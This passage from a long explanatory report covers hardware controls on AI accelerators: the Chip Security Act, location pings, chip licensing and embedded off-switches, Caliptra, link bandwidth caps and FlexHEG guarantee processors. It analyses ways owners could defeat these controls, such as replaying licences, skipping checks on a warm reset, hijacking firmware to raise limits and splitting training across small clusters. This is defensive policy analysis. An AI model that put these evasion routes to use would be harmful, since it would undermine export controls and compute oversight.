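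Industry groups have opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade bodies in calling the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026, according to Infobae, the association objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. A later version of the bill mentioned possible "workload verification methods". In Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI, another trade body, argued that even the suggestion of reporting customers' tasks to Washington would make foreign buyers trust American chips less.

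Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed chips, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives said privately that the company could of course meet the technical requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is weak evidence, because the remark was unrecorded and he wants the bill to pass. Fleet Intelligence is much better evidence that Nvidia thinks it can meet the requirements, because the company would hardly require customers to use a tool it considered unworkable. The industry has a better case when it calls the technology untested, at least for accuracy against owners who are trying to cheat.

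Foreign buyers' distrust is also an obstacle. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a more private method, in which the chip sends the challenge and times the landmark's reply. The chip could then sign a statement that it is in a permitted area without revealing where. But the verifier would have to trust the chip's clock and calculations as well as its key, which requires more than present roots of trust provide.

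The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that pings are more cost-effective than physical inspections, which gives the bill's supporters a useful argument. CSET considers these the two best methods of locating AI chips, and it recommends a ping-based system supported by a small number of inspections. The IAPS estimates make the cost finding plausible. They put a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is $25 to $125 for each of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers. The cost per GPU would fall if more chips used the network, whereas the cost of inspections rises with every additional site.

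The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, already included it. Infobae, however, described its inclusion as still under consideration. Marketplace reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering the chip measures, as negotiations over the final defence bill continued.

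### What happens to a chip in the wrong place

Even if a landmark proved that an accelerator was in a forbidden country, the accelerator would keep working, because the check produces a signed reply and a time, and neither is connected to the compute cores. The design document suggests that future chips could slow down or stop after failing a location check, but only once designers have thoroughly validated the check's accuracy and security.

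The Chip Security Act would not change this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The quoted words don't forbid such mechanisms, although the group says the bill explicitly does, so a manufacturer could apparently still add one voluntarily.

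BIS could still use the evidence to investigate the exporter, seek penalties and stop further sales to the same buyer, though stopping sales would affect only a buyer who wants more chips.

An accelerator can also be where it should be while someone elsewhere uses it. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. Those chips would pass a location check. The Commerce Department has introduced separate rules on remote access, which depend on cloud companies knowing their customers.

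Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further than locating chips and require advanced processors to have a licence to operate.

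## Licensing: making operation depend on permission

A location check does not stop a chip in the wrong country from working. A licensed chip would stop working when its licence expired, so a regulator could shut it down by not renewing the licence. Each licence names one chip, an amount of use and the authority that signed it.

Chips already check signatures when they verify their firmware. A firmware signature shows that the manufacturer released the code, and it is valid on every chip of that model until someone retires that version. A licence, by contrast, covers a single chip and expires, whatever code the chip is running. Where firmware checks the licence, licensing still depends on firmware verification, because an owner who could load different firmware could run the chip without a licence.

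### The 2024 firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal form of offline licensing that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and a licence number, and the regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a realistic speed for a datacenter GPU. The chip handles its licences as follows.

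1. It starts with secure boot, which refuses firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed or has retired.
2. The firmware searches the chip's permanent storage for a licence.
3. It checks that the chip ID matches, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is sensible (not negative, for instance), and that the regulator's signature is valid. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes.
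4. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
5. While the chip works, the firmware lowers the meter as clock cycles pass.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Petrie prefers clock cycles to other measures partly because they track time in use most closely, and a rule about time is simple to write. Cycles don't measure arithmetic accurately, but that hardly matters when the aim is only to turn a chip on or off. All AI chips can count cycles. They probably also have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering with one of them.

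Licensing could require little paperwork. An owner would send the regulator a list of chip IDs, even by email, and the regulator would sign licences for the chip maker to distribute. Petrie opposes letting chip makers decide who gets a licence, because refusing customers is bad publicity. If an inspector found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them. Failing a registry or location check would then have a consequence, which it now lacks.

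Petrie estimates that a chip maker could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and could deploy the system within a year. He thinks the system would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some GPUs in 2021, because those limits had to recognise a type of workload. These are an outsider's rough estimates. He infers from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 has the necessary security features, but he doesn't know how much protected storage it has left.

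The one-year estimate also depends on owners of existing chips installing the update, and the owner of a smuggled chip has a strong incentive not to. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. That would persuade a cloud company that buys chips every year, but not a buyer who never expected a warranty.

He admits several other weaknesses. The firmware must often compare the meter with the allowance, and an owner might find a way to avoid the comparison or disable the halt. One flawed firmware release could unlock every chip that still accepts it. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could write unlimited licences.

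Owners could also stockpile licences. Cycles pass only while a chip is running, so a stored licence doesn't expire. An owner who obtained two years' worth of licences in one year could run the chip for another year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that, before granting more licences, the regulator require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

### What Caliptra could supply

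Caliptra already has the parts of this design that concern identity and signatures, but not those that remember, count or stop.

| Step in the 2024 design | What Caliptra offers | What a designer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unapproved firmware | Firmware authorisation in subsystem mode | Wiring that makes the GO bit effective |
| Store unused licences | No storage of its own | Ordinary flash memory, since the signature reveals any change |
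| Match a licence to the chip | A unique key and a serial number in fuses | Nothing |
| Check the regulator's signature | Commands that verify signatures | Firmware that submits the licence and acts on the answer |
| Record a used licence | One-way counters for firmware versions | A separate counter or protected rewritable memory |
| Count down the allowance | No service for this | A cycle counter that the owner can't reset |
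| Halt at zero | No service for this | A control point that can stop the compute cores |

CHIPS Alliance lists the services Caliptra provides to the rest of the chip: loading firmware, providing identity, storing measurements, checking signatures and performing general cryptography. The list does not include a trusted clock, protected rewritable storage or a way to interrupt a workload. Caliptra has a watchdog timer, but it detects when a processor has hung and does not track the date. Petrie's use of clock cycles avoids the need for a calendar, but the chip must still count the cycles reliably.

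CHIPS Alliance also intends vendors to adopt Caliptra's code without modification, so licensing code would most naturally go in the vendor's own firmware on the manufacturer control unit (MCU). Caliptra would confirm that the licensing code was genuine and verify signatures for it, but the vendor's code and circuits would determine whether the accelerator stopped at zero.

### A chip that never restarts

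The easiest licence check to build on Caliptra 2.x is one that runs at start-up. The MCU's firmware would use Caliptra to verify a licence, and would start the firmware for the compute cores only if the verification succeeded.

Suppose an accelerator passes this check on 1 January with a licence meant to last a week, and its owner never turns it off. In February the regulator learns that the owner is training a forbidden model and stops issuing licences, but the accelerator does not check again while it stays on. It can finish a 289-day training run on the 1 January licence.

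Even a restart might not trigger the licence check. Caliptra has both a cold reset and a warm reset, during which the power stays on. To save time, the ROM doesn't derive keys or load Caliptra's firmware during a warm reset. If the designer had attached the licence check to firmware loading, a warm reset would skip the check too.

A continuing gate would halt this accelerator in the second week of January, when its meter reached zero, even if nobody restarted the chip. Such a gate requires the features in the last two rows of the table, a protected counter and a control point in the data path.

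A licence check at start-up is still useful, because a chip diverted in transit would never have received a licence and so would not start. For stolen shipments, this check may be nearly as good as a continuing one, but it is close to useless against an owner who obtains a licence honestly and then breaks its terms.

### An old licence after a power cut

Now suppose the accelerator has a good meter. It accepts licence number 17, works for six days and loses power. When it restarts, its working memory is empty, and the owner presents licence 17 again. The signature is valid and the chip ID matches. Unless the chip has stored a record of using number 17 that survives the power loss, it will accept the licence again, and the owner can repeat this every week for years.

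Ordinary flash memory is as unsafe for this record as it is for a usage total, so Petrie suggests using fuses, which chips also use to record firmware versions. A simple counter uses up one fuse per step, and he expects a chip to have perhaps tens or hundreds of unused fuses.

Five years of continuous work would take about 268 licences of 6.8 days each. With 64 fuses, the minimum that CHIPS Alliance requires for firmware versions, each licence would have to last more than four weeks. Petrie proposes larger allowances for this reason. But with larger allowances, the regulator might have to wait four weeks for the last chips to halt, even if nobody had stockpiled licences.

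Restarts are a worse problem, and larger allowances don't solve it. In Petrie's design, the chip loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off, so every cold start uses a new licence and another fuse. A chip with 64 fuses could start 64 times, after which a lawful owner couldn't use it, however many licences the regulator was willing to issue. Firmware counters don't run out this way, because a vendor retires few versions in a chip's lifetime and an ordinary restart burns no fuse.

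For chips without suitable storage, Petrie offers an alternative that needs no record of old licences. At every start, the chip generates a request containing a random number. The owner sends the request to the regulator, who signs and returns it as a licence. After a power cut, the chip chooses a new number, so the old licence no longer matches.

This alternative suits Caliptra much better than the fuse counter does. Caliptra has a random number generator, a device identity and signature checking, so a vendor could build a replay-proof start-up gate mostly from existing parts. However, somebody would have to carry a message to the regulator and back after every power cut, which makes the scheme barely offline.

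A working scheme needs both a meter and protection against replay, such as a fresh random number. The random number controls only start-up, so a chip without a meter that obtained a fresh licence on 1 January would still run all year. With a perfect meter but no replay protection, the chip would halt every week and start again on the same licence.

### Authorisation blocks in the compute circuits

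The small security blocks that Ansari considers as usage meters are primarily off-switches. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of them in each accelerator and giving each a simple job that the chip needs. One block might perform additions, while another might route each data packet left or right according to the first bit of its address.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and does not work. It generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser, probably a regulator. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

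This handles both earlier cases. An accelerator that never restarts still uses up its allowances. An old licence fails after a power cut because the block has generated a new number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

It also removes the step in which firmware detects that the allowance has run out and sends the chip a halt command. The block that holds the allowance enforces it directly, so an attacker has no separate command to suppress. Firmware only carries messages, and the scheme doesn't depend on it being trustworthy. The blocks contain the authoriser's public key but no secret. To use the chip without permission, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

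Petrie calls this arrangement a deadman's switch. He chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline. A chip that stops unless it receives permission from the authoriser doesn't need an "off" signal.

This is the strongest published licensing design, and it makes almost no use of Caliptra. Each block has its own random number generator and signature checker, and an ordinary microcontroller can collect the random numbers and distribute the licences. Caliptra could still attest the rest of the chip's firmware, but the off-switch would work without it.

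Petrie also sketches other block designs, so that a single flaw would not unlock the whole chip. One uses no random numbers and instead burns a fuse for each licence. He estimates that daily licences over five years would require 2,000 fuses per block, so a thousand such blocks would need two million. Burning a fuse takes a higher voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might disable that supply.

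The hardware design requires new chips. Petrie analyses it on paper, reports no prototype, and expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout. Ansari calls Petrie's design the most detailed for a hardware kill switch, but describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical and treats development time as an unresolved constraint. The firmware design could be ready much sooner but would give weaker protection. Petrie intended it as a first stage and suggested using the same licence format for later hardware, so that regulators could set up their procedures while the hardware was being developed.

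### Intel On Demand

The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which Intel introduced with its server processors in 2023. Customers paid to unlock features already built into the chip, such as circuits that speed up compression and encryption, and the processor checked a signed licence before enabling them. It is unclear whether Intel still offers the scheme for new processors.

Intel On Demand is good evidence that a chip maker can issue licences for individual processors and have customers install them, but much weaker evidence that licensing can restrain an unwilling owner. The processor still worked without a licence, and a customer who had bought a feature outright could keep using it, so Intel didn't need to stop work in progress. Intel also had only a fee to lose if somebody cheated. An accelerator licence would control the whole chip, and a government might spend a great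 deal to defeat it.

### Foster's planned bill

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write two sets of rules within six months. One would require tracking of exported chips. The other, which the article described as technologically more complex, would prevent chips from booting without a proper export licence. Ten days later, Reuters described the new Chip Security Act without mentioning a licence check. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, which summarises the main chip bills before Congress in late 2026, doesn't mention one either.

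The separate bill that Foster plans for 2027 would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026). ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* says the chip would need an active licence to operate. Both articles retell the same *MIT Technology Review* report, and neither quotes a draft of the bill.

How much new hardware the bill requires will depend on its final wording. If a chip only has to check its licence before it boots or connects, a start-up gate would comply. Caliptra 2.x could help provide one, but the gate would not affect chips that were already running. If the licence has to remain active while the chip works, manufacturers would need a protected meter and a way to halt the compute cores.

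Implementing the bill would also require someone to issue the digital licences. An export licence is a legal permission to ship goods to a buyer, and it isn't normally used up as the buyer operates them. The Commerce Department, or a body acting for it, would have to turn that permission into a signed file for each chip and keep renewing the file as long as the owner followed the rules.

### Outages, lost keys and political misuse

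Even a lawful chip stops if its licence fails to arrive. Hospitals, banks and every other user of AI accelerators would therefore depend on the issuer to keep their chips running.

To guard against network outages, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency delivery routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. This is reasonable for a chip that stays on. But the blocks in his 2025 design lose their allowances when the power fails, so a storm that cut both electricity and communications would leave a data centre unable to restart its accelerators, however recently it had renewed their licences. The 2024 design handles this better because an owner can store several unused licences on the chip, but this also makes stockpiling possible. A regulator who wants a quick shutdown has to accept that outages will stop some lawful chips.

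The issuer would also have to sign licences at a high rate. To calculate how often random numbers might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. On those assumptions, the issuer would sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, with keys that it must guard more carefully than almost any others.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of those keys, all the chips that relied on them would stop permanently. Petrie recommends storing the keys in tamper-resistant devices and keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. However, each backup is another target for theft, and a thief who obtained the keys could license any chip that relied on them. To protect against theft, Petrie recommends requiring signatures from several independent parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. If any two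 of three key-holders can jointly issue a licence, licensing can continue after one key is lost, and a thief with only one key cannot issue a licence.

Recovering from a key theft would be easier in the firmware design, since the manufacturer could release an update with a new key for the regulator and retire the old firmware. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so an owner can't substitute another key, but nobody can replace it after a theft in chips already sold.

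Political misuse is harder to address with engineering. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether other countries can accept an American power to shut down their chips remotely. Nvidia could respond to China's suspicion of location features by denying that they were backdoors, but it could not so easily deny that a licensing system gives the issuer power over foreign data centres, because that is the system's purpose. In a trade dispute, the issuer could use that power just by withholding licences.

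Petrie leaves open who would authorise chips, and mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. Sharing the decision between countries is the best available answer, but its effect depends on how many must sign. If any *k* of *n* issuers can grant a licence, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block one by refusing to sign. With five issuers and a rule that all must sign, any single government can shut down everybody's chips. If one signature is enough, all five would have to refuse before a lawful chip stopped, but the least careful issuer could license a smuggler. Requiring three signatures makes wrongful licensing and wrongful blocking equally difficult, since each would take three issuers. States that distrust one another might agree to that, though Washington seems unlikely to give up its veto over American chips.

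Governments can avoid most of these risks with rented accelerators, because a cloud provider can already suspend a customer's account without any change to the chip. Ansari rates this as currently deployable. Suspending accounts has no effect on owners who run their own machines, and a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

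## Enforced limits on performance, interconnect and workload

An enforced limit caps an accelerator's speed, interconnect or workload but leaves it running, whereas an expired licence stops it completely. A well-chosen limit could let a small company run its models undisturbed, while requiring a developer who wanted 10,000 chips for one training run to get further permission.

### What each limit has to observe

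| Limit on | What a circuit must observe | Roughly how fast it must react | Where it could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | Clock rate, power or completed operations | Within milliseconds | Clock and power management, or memory controllers |
| Links to other chips | Size and destination of every packet | Before the packet leaves, in under a microsecond | Link controllers, network cards or switches |
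| Type of computation | Commands, their data, and often where that data came from | Before each command starts, within microseconds | Command processors, or a separate processor on the data path |

A speed cap is the easiest of these to build. Accelerators already lower their clock speeds when they overheat or draw too much power, so a designer could add a maximum clock speed that the owner can't raise. A memory controller could also slow the chip by supplying data at a lower rate. In a licensing scheme that Ansari attributes to RAND, a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance.

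A milder cap does little to stop a well-funded developer, because training uses many chips at once. If every chip works at half speed, the developer can buy twice as many and finish in about the same time. The cap makes training more expensive, but prevents it only if the developer can't obtain more chips or can't link them together.

Link caps are meant to limit how many chips developers can link. Enforcing them requires only the size and destination of each packet, so it reveals little about the customer's work.

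Enforcing a rule about the type of computation requires much more information. The natural control point is the command processor, which receives jobs from the host computer and starts them on the compute cores. But a matrix multiplication looks much the same in a forbidden training run as in a permitted one. To distinguish them, a circuit would need information about which model the numbers belong to and how much work other chips have already done on it.

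Some of the hardware for enforcing these limits already exists. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small control cores. Some of these cores run a system processor with access to the whole GPU, including its memory controllers. Nvidia could presumably enforce a rule through that processor's firmware, though outsiders couldn't easily check the firmware.

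### Why Caliptra can't police the traffic

According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 moves about 3 TB a second to and from its memory, 900 GB a second over NVLink and 128 GB a second over PCIe. Caliptra's mailbox holds 128 KiB. To inspect all NVLink traffic at full speed, Caliptra would have to empty the mailbox and check its contents nearly 7 million times a second. For memory traffic, it would have to do so about 23 million times a second. If each check took one millisecond, Caliptra could inspect about 131 MB a second, or about one byte in every 7,000 that cross NVLink.

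Caliptra belongs to the control plane and the traffic doesn't pass through it, so a faster mailbox wouldn't solve the problem. But a limit is a number that rarely changes. Caliptra can check once, at start-up, that the right authority signed the number, and a simple circuit in the link controller can then apply it to every packet. OCP L.O.C.K. divides the work in a similar way, with Caliptra releasing the storage key and a separate engine encrypting the data at full speed.

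### A signed bandwidth limit from start-up to report

Suppose a regulator lets the 128 accelerators in a pod exchange data freely with each other but allows each to send only 8 MB a second outside the pod, or about 1 GB a second in total. A designer could enforce this limit on an accelerator with Caliptra in subsystem mode as follows.

1. At each cold reset, the link controller starts with all links to other chips closed.
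2. The manufacturer control unit (MCU) fetches a settings file that the regulator has signed. It contains the chip's identity, the identities of its 127 partners, the 8 MB limit and a version number.
3. The MCU asks Caliptra to verify the signature and sends it the file's hash to record as a measurement.
4. If the signature is valid and the file is meant for this chip, the MCU copies the settings into the link controller and locks them until the next cold reset.
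5. The link controller delays any outside packet that would exceed the limit.
6. When a verifier sends a nonce, Caliptra signs a report that includes the measurement. The verifier checks that it matches the file the regulator issued.

For step 5, the link controller could use a token bucket, a standard method in networking. It keeps a credit, measured in bytes, which grows at a rate *r* up to a maximum *b*. Each packet uses up credit equal to its size and waits if there isn't enough. In any period of *T* seconds, the chip can therefore send at most

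*b* + *rT*

bytes outside the pod. With *r* = 8 MB a second and *b* = 1 MB, that is about 691 GB a day. The method requires only a counter and a comparison, which a small circuit can perform at the speed of the link.

The attestation report covers the settings file but not the limit set in the link controller. An attacker who hijacked the MCU's firmware before step 4 could give Caliptra the genuine file and set a higher limit in the link controller. To prevent this, the designer could let Caliptra's hardware write the limit directly, as L.O.C.K. does with storage keys. That would require a new path between Caliptra and the link controller, and a change to Caliptra.

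The limit must also cover every data path out of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can't use NVLink could send data over PCIe to the server's CPU and on to other accelerators. PCIe is slower than NVLink, but a link at 128 GB a second is still 16,000 times faster than the limit in the example. They suggest adding delay to PCIe connections as a further deterrent.

### Knowing which chip is at the other end

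A link controller that allows 127 partners has to recognise them, which is difficult in a large cluster. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Cluster management software tracks the whole layout, but the owner controls it.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves the accelerator and giving the keys only to permitted partners. A chip outside the group could still receive the data but couldn't read it. Petrie and Aarne describe how a cluster could form under such a scheme. The operator declares which chips need to communicate. A security processor on each chip asks an outside authority to approve its list of partners, possibly with a limit on bandwidth or time. It then creates a session key for its outgoing data and sends each approved partner an encrypted copy of that key.

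If each chip uses one session key for everything it sends, it doesn't have to encrypt the same data separately for every recipient. But anyone who compromised one chip could read or forge data from every chip that had sent it a key. Switches that perform calculations on passing data would also need keys, so they would need the same protection as the accelerators.

Encryption also takes work. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations a second. For NVLink this gives

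900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3%

The same calculation gives 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for memory traffic. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might do better. The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe, and confidential computing across several GPUs would probably require them for NVLink. Demand from cloud customers may therefore lead a vendor to add much of the hardware that link caps need.

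Fixed sets have a practical disadvantage because accelerators fail. A pod that accepts only its original 128 chips shrinks with each failure, but a procedure for admitting replacements could also admit extra chips. An adjustable list makes repairs easier, but somebody must approve each change.

### How much training a link cap prevents

In distributed training, groups of chips, called pods, work on different data and regularly exchange gradients, the values used to update the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights and two bytes per gradient, each exchange is 200 GB. A pod limited to 1 GB per second would need at least 200 seconds to send that much data. If the computing between exchanges takes 10 seconds, the pod spends 95% of its time waiting.

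Text generation needs far less bandwidth. At 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and four bytes per token, the pod would send 0.4 MB a second, or 1/2,500 of the limit. Scher and Thiergart favour link caps for this reason. In their similar example, 128 closely linked chips have enough outside bandwidth to send generated text but not gradients.

The effect of such a rule depends heavily on its wording. Ansari mentions a proposal, prompted by a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to restrict communication between chips to less than 1 GB a second outside an authorised pod. If that limit applied to each chip, the 128 chips could together send 128 GB a second, exchange the gradients in 1.6 seconds and spend 86% of their time computing.

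Newer training methods are a bigger problem because they exchange gradients less often. Suppose each pod trains alone for 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, before a 200-second exchange. Even with a cap of 1 GB a second for the whole pod, the pod would spend 96% of its time computing. A regulator could lower the cap to 10 MB a second, which would reduce that share to 20% and still leave plenty of bandwidth for text. But if the cap also covered incoming data, loading a new 200 GB model would take more than five hours.

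Infrequent exchanges can make training less effective, so these percentages overstate what the developer gains. But Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training while allowing other large computations.

To comply with the American export rules of 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for China, a version of the H100 with NVLink slowed from 900 GB a second to 400. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. This is good evidence that halving the link speed doesn't prevent serious training, but we can infer little from it about a cap hundreds of times lower.

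Ansari rates link limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest feasibility grade, and limits in the surrounding network as near-term. Scher and Thiergart think link caps need only minor changes to existing technology, but they assume that inspectors can enter and monitor the data centre. Both judgements are reasonable, because an inspector who controls the cables can limit a pod today, while a chip that must limit itself in an unsupervised building needs new hardware.

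### Nvidia's hash-rate limiter

Nvidia has already sold chips that slow down for a particular type of work. In February 2021, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up the cards that gamers wanted, and Nvidia was introducing separate processors for mining.

The card's driver (the software a computer uses to operate the card), chip and firmware worked together to enforce the limit. Nvidia said that the driver detected attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm. A secure handshake between the three parts was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

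The original limiter failed in less than three weeks. Nvidia put a revised version on more cards from May 2021, and by August miners had recovered about 70% of full speed on some of them. In May 2022, four months before Ethereum stopped using mining, the mining company NiceHash claimed to have restored full speed. So the revised limiter worked fully for a few months and partly for about a year.

This shows that a chip maker can put a workload limit into a mass-market product. A year's delay might be useful in AI, where a model can go out of date in that time. But Nvidia had an unusually easy target, because every Ethereum miner had to perform the same calculation for the network to accept the result. AI developers can train a model in many different ways, and they may have much more to gain from defeating a limit than miners did.

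### A guarantee processor on the data path

The most ambitious proposal for enforcing limits is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It takes the guarded processor that Ansari considers for usage metering, calls it a guarantee processor, and encloses it with the accelerator in a casing that reacts to tampering. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) outlined the central idea that instructions must pass through the guarantee processor before the accelerator can load them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a design.

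The guarantee processor acts through an interlock, a component on the accelerator's main data path. In the full design, all data and instructions enter through the interlock, so the processor can inspect them, encrypt what leaves, and block instructions it hasn't permitted. The processor could also enforce a rule by cutting off communication or reducing the accelerator's power. The casing protects these connections. If someone opens it, sensors trigger erasure of the secret keys and can also permanently disable the accelerator.

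Caliptra could confirm which rules the guarantee processor had loaded. The guarantee processor could then apply them to the workload as it runs, for example to:

- stop a training run when the total computation reached a threshold
- refuse to continue training a large model until the developer had run a required safety test
- encrypt a finished model so that only approved accelerators could run it
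- block the accelerator if its owner hadn't installed the latest rules, for instance within three months.

To limit a training run, guarantee processors would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and an accelerator is about to merge two versions of a model with receipts for 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> exceeds the limit, so the guarantee processor would block the merge.

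But if both versions came from an earlier one that took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the sum counts that work twice. The true total is 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the processor should have allowed the step. In a real cluster, chips may combine results every few seconds, and a simple sum would more than double each time. Two chips that each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and combined their results every 10 seconds would appear to reach the limit in about six minutes. A useful receipt therefore has to record which earlier results it includes. Petrie and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2024, and Petrie and Aarne have since proposed a more detailed scheme for counting across accelerators.

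In principle, software could prove the same facts without a guarantee processor by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the computation. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. They also only prove what happened and, unlike an interlock, can't stop a computation.

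### What FlexHEG would cost, and what exists

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% if senior leaders supported the scheme. Encrypting NVLink traffic alone might take 3% of an H100's capacity. They would also like the guarantee processor to be able to check the work of one of the 192 main compute units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would need about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. The casing must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single accelerator, and nobody has published a price for such a casing.

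Replacing the network card would be cheaper than redesigning the accelerator. The card carries traffic between servers, and current cards handle about 100 GB a second, a ninth of the H100's NVLink rate. Other companies can make the card without Nvidia's help, as Amazon is doing for its Nvidia systems. But traffic that stays on NVLink doesn't pass through the network card. In Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in one rack, the card could limit communication between racks but not among the GPUs inside.

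Little of this exists so far. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts. It cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, and they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but measuring power doesn't give it control over the chip's instructions.

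Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version of FlexHEG, retrofitted to existing chips, could be designed and tested in less than two years. But in April 2026, Ansari still graded FlexHEG as "requires R&D". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some variant is feasible but concedes that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules.

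Even a perfect guarantee processor would govern only the accelerators that contain one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists large stockpiles of older chips and secret production of new ones among the ways to circumvent the system. Petrie and Aarne expect chips with integrated guarantee processors to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development.

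### Keeping the rule and changing the computation

A developer can also comply with a rule about workloads while defeating its purpose. Ansari cites four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to obtain a more capable model without exceeding a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per training run.

| What the developer does | Could a guarantee processor catch it? |
|---|---|
| Improves a finished model with further training | Probably, if the model's receipt stays with it |
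| Enlarges a finished model and continues training | Probably, for the same reason |
| Trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one | Only if those outputs carry receipts too |
| Gives a finished model more computation for each answer | Not with a rule that covers only training |

Receipts deal fairly well with the first two methods because the weights pass from one run to the next. Training on another model's outputs is harder to detect because those outputs may be ordinary text, which someone can export from the system and bring back as an innocent-looking dataset. A regulator could treat all text from large models as part of those models' training compute, but that rule might require receipts for ordinary documents, such as a product manual that a company wrote with a chatbot.

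Extra computation for each answer involves no training. A regulator could limit this computation too, but the limit would also affect heavy users of the model.

If a guarantee processor classified workloads automatically, users could try to disguise forbidden runs in the same ways they would to evade a usage meter. A stricter classifier would catch more forbidden runs but also interrupt more permitted work.

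Petrie and Aarne describe two stricter approaches. Developers could declare what each operation contributes to, and the guarantee processor would check the declarations as the work runs. Alternatively, developers could reach the hardware only through a restricted set of programming functions, which would block some workloads or make them easier to check. Under either approach, disguising a workload is much less useful if the processor blocks any work it can't verify. But a researcher with a harmless new method would have to wait for somebody to extend the rules to cover it.

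A maximum cluster size avoids most of this trouble for small users, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests it as a minimal rule for them. The processor would only need to count the chips taking part, not interpret the workload. A developer can't evade that rule by relabelling the computation, but could still divide a training run among many small clusters that exchange data only occasionally.

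## When the chip's owner is the adversary

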